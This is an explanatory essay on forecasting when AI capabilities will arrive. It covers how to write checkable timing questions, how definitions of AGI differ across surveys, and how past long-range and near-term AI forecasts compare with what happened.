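# Forecasting when AI breakthroughs will come, and how confident to be

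## What a timing forecast claims and how to make it checkable

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability and what will follow. Officials use the estimates to set policy, investors to decide where to put money, and lab heads to plan research. The methods include surveys of researchers, prediction markets, models that project the growth of computing power, and simple extrapolation of measured trends. The usual result is a timing forecast, which gives the probabilities that a defined event will have happened by given dates.

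Forecasters disagree about how confident such a forecast can be. Some argue that further progress looks close to certain because companies are putting unprecedented sums into chips and data centres. Others answer that investment doesn't show when a discovery will come, and that AI has already been through "winters" in which research went dormant. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, see some merit in both positions. They treat investment as evidence because informed people have a stake in being right, but they also note that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tight credit, public backlash or regulation could end the boom. Recent progress has favoured the optimists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored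 forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little.

A good part of this quarrel runs together claims that need different evidence.

### Progress, a capability, an economy

Someone who predicts that "AI will change everything by 2030" may mean that AI systems will keep improving, that they will have a particular ability by then (such as finishing a month's programming work unaided), or that employment and growth will look different. Heavy investment is most directly relevant to the first claim. To predict that a particular ability will exist by a given date, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much progress that ability requires, which is often the hard part.

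The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how AI models' performance at adding large numbers jumped once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving steadily as developers made the models bigger. A forecaster who expected general improvement would have been right throughout, but that expectation gave no date for the jump. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

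Predicting AI's economic effects from its abilities takes another argument. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when ordinary products and workflows use it, and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but the exact meaning varies, and the differences matter a great deal. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity lagged its first adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AI may not be the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*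 likewise separates large gains on tests from wider social effects, which may or may not follow.

### Reading a forecast

A good forecast of a date spreads probability over many dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026 it asked about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median forecast gives a 25% chance that it arrives in 2039 or earlier, 50% in 2050 or earlier, and 75% in 2065 or earlier.

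The median of that spread is 2050, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The middle half of the probability lies between 2039 and 2065. The 26-year width of that interval is a better guide to the experts' state of mind than the median is.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" is a stronger claim than the panel made, because it leaves out the "if". A single forecaster with exactly the panel's numbers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%. The chance would be 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so their overall even-odds date would fall somewhere in the late 2050s. Medians across a group need not multiply this neatly, but the overall chances would still be lower than the conditional ones.

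A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before, which gives the forecaster a starting point. For example, Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems) often saturate within two years of release. A saturated benchmark is so nearly solved that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. A forecaster considering a new benchmark could start from that two-year figure and then adjust.

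Forecasters of AI also use two quantities, training compute and the time horizon. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR publishes time horizons for software tasks. These depend heavily on the success rate, so a horizon quoted without it is incomplete. In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. In April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half, even though newer models had come out.

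### Writing a question that someone can settle

A checkable question names an event, a way of measuring it, a threshold, a deadline, a judge, and a rule for what happens if the measure changes or disappears. Without these details, people can disagree about whether the forecast was right.

The annual State of AI Report publishes predictions and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) page lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, 13 of which were graded "partial". The 2021 prediction that the market value of ASML, a maker of chip-making machines, would reach $500 billion was easy to grade. The value was about $165 billion a year later, so the prediction was a miss. The 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion "without major alternatives appearing" was harder to grade, because it included no measure of discussion and no test for a major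 alternative. It was graded "partial", with the note "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

A forecast is also hard to check when it sets no threshold. The 2025 prediction that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery" was also judged only partly correct. Several groups reported discoveries, but people did not broadly agree that they were significant, and the prediction did not specify what would count as "meaningful."

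Mistakes with deadlines are harder to notice. One 2025 prediction was that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026. The forecasters graded it "partial" before the November elections had taken place. One sentence in the original prediction matching the grading date to the event would have prevented this.

Someone then has to judge the forecast, preferably by rules they cannot change. In 2023 the same authors made a prediction about a large AI company and an inference-focused chip company (inference means running a trained model). The published verdict is a hit, with a note that the 2024 edition had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". The change may well have been reasonable, but forecasters who write, reword and grade their own questions can be generous to themselves at each step.

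People most often forget to set a rule for what happens if the measure changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a question about accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark whose set of hard programming problems changes over time. Soon after the survey closed, a model reached 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025, a level the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. The same model might score lower on a later, harder set. Whether the 33% counts depends on which set the question uses, so whoever writes the question should name the set in advance.

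A forecast should also state its probability as a number. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) ran an experiment with 1,202 people to test how well readers recover the probability a writer intended. Numbers, alone or beside words, worked better than words alone, even though the words came from a scheme that gave them fixed numerical meanings, which most forecasts that say "likely" lack.

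### One future, two dates 69 years apart

Even a carefully worded question can influence the forecasts people give. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. Some estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

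An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation should be automatable too, so full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet the surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't limited to one sample.

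Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out that the questions differed in more than the key word. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make automation feel further off than picturing "tasks" does. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added that some people may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. That is easy to believe, because although the wording excluded economic deployment, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring it in their summary of the survey.

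A second experiment in the survey is cleaner because only the form of the answer changed, while the event stayed the same. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Counting from 2023, HLMI reached a 50% chance in 17 years (2040) in the first group's answers and in 34 years (2057) in the second group's. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers.

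Turning survey answers into a published median adds some uncertainty. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's three points, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. These choices matter most for distant dates. The 2116 figure lies 93 years after the survey, but respondents who supplied probabilities usually did so for at most 50 years ahead, so estimates beyond that point depend largely on the shape of the fitted curve.

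Changes in the answers to an identically worded question are more reliable than any single date. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the HLMI median moved from 2060 to 2047 and the full-automation median from 2164 to 2116. Any bias from the wording of the two questions was present in both years, so the shift toward earlier dates probably reflects a real change of opinion. The headline of the next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, includes the words "sooner than we thought". Judging whether opinion was accurate requires looking at the surveys' track record.

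### What people mean by AGI

Outside a single survey series, wording varies. The abbreviation HLMI has at least three meanings. Grace and colleagues' definition covers every task, including physical work. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an account of a 2019 survey, it stands for "human-level" machine intelligence and requires only that machines beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* to mean being better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work such as wiring a house. The group also has its own milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best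 human researchers without AI.

| Source | Milestone | What has to be true | Date given | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | Machines beat workers on quality and cost at every task | 2047 (median) | Science continues without major disruption |
| Grace and colleagues | Full automation of labor | The same, for every occupation | 2116 (median) | None stated |
| AI Futures Project | HLMI | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 (median) | None stated |
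| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% chance) |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | A company would choose its AI researchers over the best human ones | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
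| State of AI Report | AGI | Not defined | 2027 | None stated |

The dates in the table run from 2027 to 2116, but they are not all forecasts of the same event. A person could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI, as LEAP defines it, decades later without contradiction, though they would need a reason to think that machines better than anyone at AI research would take so long to do the work of lawyers and accountants. Nobody can say what would make the State of AI Report's entry wrong. It reads, in full, "AGI 2027," although it appears beside predictions as specific as a new Visa or Mastercard dispute rule for purchases by AI agents.

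Definitions also change when forecasts are reported. The main text of the LEAP article sets the bar for AGI at the 90th-percentile professional, with the cap on cost, but a footnote sets it at top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no cap. Sarma and colleagues at one point pair the 2047 date with an older definition of HLMI, which requires machines only to match a typical human in most professions, a much lower bar than the one respondents were given. Agreeing on definitions will not end the dispute, though, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people with the same training, employer and data often reach very different conclusions.

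### A head count reported as a probability

The first LEAP survey, in 2025, shows why forecasting questions need careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then pick each one as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The published report described this as a 23% chance of a world that most closely mirrors that scenario, although the question had asked for a share of panellists rather than a probability.

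A share of people is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate wins. The blogger known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through what the confusion does to the numbers. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that about 86% of the panel will pick "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that about 20% will pick it even if progress is not. The expected share is then

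0.23 × 0.86 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.35.

So an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% probability should answer 35% under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. The best answer would be 20% under a rule that penalises the absolute error. Under the same assumptions as the 35% figure, an expert who answered the literal question with 23% would think rapid progress has a probability of only about 5%.

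Nobody knows how many respondents did any of this. The scenario descriptions filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster has said that he misread the question. Some of the 23% figures are probably respondents' own beliefs and others are guesses about a vote, and there is no way to tell from the data which are which.

The institute corrected the text, which now gives the 23% as a share of panellists. It defended the question's design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote of the panel can be counted and the forecasts scored against it. It also said the report's main findings did not rest on this question. titotal grants both points, and suggests asking first for the probability of each scenario and then for a forecast of the panel's verdict. That seems right, since the second question can be scored but doesn't give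 the probability directly.

The 2026 question on AGI is better designed because its answer is the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. That probability depends on the panellists' standards as well as on the technology, so an expert who expects colleagues to keep raising their standards for AGI should give a lower probability, or a later year, than their own belief about the technology would suggest.

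### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report's two-word forecast can serve as the exercise. "2027" might mean during the year or by the end of it, and the authors plan to grade their predictions in 2027, possibly before the year is over. "AGI" might mean anything in the table. One checkable version, which borrows LEAP's standard, would be:

> Before 1 January 2028, will an AI system that any business can buy outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025? It must do so on at least 90% of the listed tasks in each of 20 desk occupations, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The organisers publish the occupations, the tasks and the names of five judges before forecasting opens. The judges compare AI and human work without knowing which is which, and decide by majority by 30 June 2028. Results count if the system was on sale when the tests took place, even if its maker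 later withdraws it. If the judges cannot obtain results for all 20 occupations, the question is void.

The list of 20 occupations replaces LEAP's "every occupation", which no one could test in six months, so this version is somewhat easier to satisfy than LEAP's. The answer is a single probability, and a forecaster who also gives probabilities for the end of 2030 and the end of 2040 has made a timing forecast. Someone who meant the superhuman AI researcher would replace the list of occupations and keep the deadline, the judges and the rule for voiding the question.

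## How forecasts made decades ahead have fared

Once the question is checkable, a forecaster can look at how earlier answers to similar questions turned out. Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The field's first two decades fit the common rule that predicted dates are too early and new forecasts should be discounted, but anyone who applied that rule in 2022 would have been badly misled.

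### The famous early misses

In a 1957 speech, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, critics would find real aesthetic value in computer-written music, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) compares the speech with later events. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the speech.

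Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing "any work that a man can do." It is often dated to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early forecasts against their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Simon therefore missed his 1980 deadline by a wide margin. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything as strong as human-level AI, because Simon says in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even when machines can do all of them, so the passage softens the forecast less than it might seem.

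The mathematician I. J. Good gave his forecast as a range with a condition, as a good forecaster should, but the range was still far too narrow. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (roughly 1972 to 1989), if it came within a century at all. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

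Some reports of early AI hype are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is credible because Muehlhauser found many errors in the article, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did make a wrong forecast in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

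Other experts at the time were much more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The earliest known survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose the longest option, more than 50 years.

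The optimists also learned from their mistakes. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. Investors in those systems later had reason to be disappointed, but this is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making such forecasts.

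### Ninety-five dates in a spreadsheet

Famous quotations are a poor sample, so researchers tried to collect predictions systematically. The best-known analysis is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It drew on 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if predictors gave a range and the year by which they saw a 50% chance if they gave probabilities. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement, since they could mean a range or an end date.

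The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. They also clustered, with 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their spread looked much like that of the others. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved the predictions. This didn't surprise them, because experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received any. They rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

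The conclusion about experts rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. An AI researcher who built a model could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong made a rough recount by type of predictor.

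| Predictor | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The recount shows that the groups differ a lot after all, though each group is small. People working on AGI were the most likely to expect it within 25 years. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected AGI soon. The recount doesn't show whether any group was more accurate. Armstrong still found that every group except "others" tended to predict AI in a couple of decades.

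AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses a made-up case to explain a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, all of the 10-year predictions have failed, along with two thirds of the 20-year ones and one third of the 30-year ones. The failures skew toward short predictions even though people made the same mix of predictions each time. If failed predictions have the same spread as the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala reported, then the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, which undercuts the inference that they share the older ones' faults.

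For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and some other entries, added a few missing predictions, and ended with 65. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. This is some evidence that forecasters weren't learning from events, since learning should have changed their answers. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and someone who knows little about a date may reasonably give a similar wait each decade. The six predictions from before 1980, however, all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which had a 1.6% probability of happening by chance.

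Even the cleaned data is weak evidence about experts in general. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a date in public also seem to give earlier dates than similar people who are surveyed. When AI Impacts compared the two, the survey medians were roughly a decade later, though the gap varied a lot and in one case the survey median was earlier.

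### Researchers' milestones, 2016 to 2024

Surveys avoid some of this selection because the organisers choose whom to ask. The AI Impacts surveys also cover narrower achievements, and those forecasts can be checked sooner than forecasts of human-level AI. In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. About 21% of those invited took part. The writer Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the median forecast was too early for six milestones and too late for six. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one miss, on when AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range.

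According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, progress in games and robotics was slower than the 2016 survey respondents expected, while progress in language and programming was faster. Moving all the forecasts later to correct for "hype" would have made the language forecasts worse.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived before the median forecast and none that arrived after it. This count is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because the earliest median was 2024 and so no forecast could yet have proved too early. The 2016 tally has the same problem to a lesser degree. But respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect only about three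 of the 32 milestones ever to arrive that early.

Respondents in 2022 expected a program to beat top poker professionals in 2027, but one had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five other milestones three months after the survey closed, when respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Respondents also did poorly at predicting which tasks AI would master first, with a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted order and the real one.

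Alexander suggests that a similar group did so much worse six years later because people pick a wait that sounds reasonable for a task of a given difficulty, whatever the year. If that were the whole explanation, the forecast dates would have moved back six years between the surveys, whereas they would not have moved at all if respondents had kept to their earlier dates. The median milestone moved back three years. Such a habit can look like foresight when the waits happen to match the pace of progress, as they did in 2016.

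The most distant forecasts moved earlier instead. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals went from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey. AI systems were proving such theorems by 2026, so the first forecast was four decades too late and the second was more than a decade too late.

The median forecast for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then fell 13 years in the 2023 survey. The most likely cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. Planned Obsolescence quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio telling a US Senate hearing that the leap in AI capabilities had surprised him and many others. Grace and colleagues also surveyed nearly four times as many people in 2023 as in 2022, so a different mix of people may explain part of the drop. Whatever the cause, such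 a large change in one year shows that the median was never a precise estimate.

This makes delays in publishing surveys a problem. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024. About seven months later, on 30 July 2025, Grace answered a forum question by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, by writing that the unpublished results "should be out soon."

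### How one model reached 2050

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, released in 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast transformative AI by calculation rather than intuition. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra's method compares how much computation it would take to train such a system with how much computation developers will be able to afford each year. When releasing the draft, Cotra warned that its numbers were "very much in flux."

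Cotra estimated the first quantity using "biological anchors", guesses based on nature. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the central one. A system comparable to a human brain might perform 10^16 operations per second when running. At about ten operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network), it would have 10^15 parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Cotra then used trends from earlier machine-learning projects to estimate the computation needed to train a network that large. The answer also depends on whether the system has to plan over seconds or years, so she calculated several versions. Another anchor was the total computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the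 possibility that all of them were far too low.

In Cotra's model, the effective compute available to developers grows for three reasons: companies spend more, chips get cheaper, and researchers find methods that need less computation for the same result. The third is called algorithmic progress, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from it. For each future year, Cotra could add up the probability she had assigned to compute requirements that developers would be able to meet by then. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the results as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median around 2050.

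Alexander reviewed the model in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra had forecast spending and chip prices well but had not accounted for companies training models for longer. The big error was in algorithmic progress, which she had assumed would add about 30% a year. The research group Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200% a year, a tripling. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies effective compute by about 14, while a yearly tripling multiplies it by about 59,000.

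Cotra's main evidence was one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this estimate because she reasoned that researchers had been optimising directly for that narrow test, and that a transformative system might need progress on several problems at once. The adjustment was reasonable, but it made the forecast worse. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and image recognition was an easy one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

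Changing the inputs moves the date a lot. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the possibility of AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it in 2025, the median became 2030. Alexander concludes that the approach was sound, but that one badly estimated input can still ruin a forecast. He also criticises people who took the model's uncertainty as a reason to relax, since the actual date could be earlier as well as later.

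The corrected figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of algorithmic progress by nearly a factor of ten, and that better data may account for much of the measured gain. Alexander supports the 2030 result mainly by noting that it matches current opinion, but current opinion is also a forecast, and both could be wrong.

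*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects the approach altogether. Multiplying several rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but not when the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities at all. Most of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from nematode worms, which the essay takes as a sign that the anchors were no longer relevant to the question. Alexander had already answered that the extreme anchors balanced out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. That defends this particular result, but a forecaster can't count on absurd inputs cancelling next time.

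A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also suspected that Cotra arrived at 2050 because it sounded reasonable, and argued that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else to get a similar date. Alexander answered that only one suitable study existed, so she had little room to choose her estimate of algorithmic progress. The commenter replied that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her forecast, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so she could have adjusted other inputs. Outsiders can't settle this, but because Cotra published her inputs, other people could find the one that mattered.

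The model's overconfidence was its more avoidable failure. It assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had argued that it was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. Using a range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithmic progress would have put far more probability on the 2030s.

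### Which way to correct

Forecasts have erred in both directions, depending on the period and the kind of task. Simon's and Good's dates were too early and those in the 2022 survey were too late, so the full record doesn't support moving every forecast later or every forecast earlier.

Selection distorts both lessons. Simon's forecast is famous because it was bold and wrong, and Shannon's caution is less memorable. When AI is slow to arrive, the forecasts that people can score are mostly ones with short timelines that failed. Once progress speeds up, people can immediately count developments that arrive earlier than forecast, but forecasts that will prove too early have not yet reached their dates. Many of the most serious forecasts cannot be scored yet. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts whose median answer was an even chance of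 high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Cotra's median date is 2050, so calling it twenty years late assumes that today's forecasts are right. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The record is more useful for deciding how wide a forecast should be. The wait for a computer chess champion was four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, the wait from 2020 would be a third as long as Cotra's median forecast. Two conspicuous cases are too few to fit a curve to, but they suggest that someone whose best guess is twelve years should also give meaningful probability to four years and to forty.

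## How forecasts made one to four years ahead have fared

Most predicted dates for human-level AI are still in the future, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Since 2022, several groups have asked people to predict specific AI results one to four years ahead. Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on technical tests. They also greatly underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, and greatly overestimated how fast public concern about AI would grow.

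### What superforecasters expected in 2022

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

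The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI did better than forecasters expected on all four of the main AI tests. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the score AI reached on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and experts gave it 21.4%. The probabilities were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, which tests knowledge across academic subjects, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

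Across the four tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than to four, because language models got much better at reasoning, and that raised all the scores together. If the results had been independent, four events at about 10% each would almost never all have happened, and the forecasts would look much worse.

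The experts' lead on AI doesn't show that they understood technology better, either. In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

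Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute explains that the rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The median did somewhat better than assuming no change, though the evidence for that is weak, and no better than extending the trend.

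### One year ahead, from the wrong starting line

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 forecasters about what would happen in 2025. They came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and were unusually bullish about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened. In the table, annualised revenue means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

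| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = a human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
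| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a good record on benchmarks, and much better than the tournament's. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecasts were too low. Some forecasters had judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, partly because forecasters expected companies to train models specifically for a benchmark that appeared in so many product announcements.

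The 40% forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combines two groups whose errors happened to cancel. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%, which is why that row has two starting values. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

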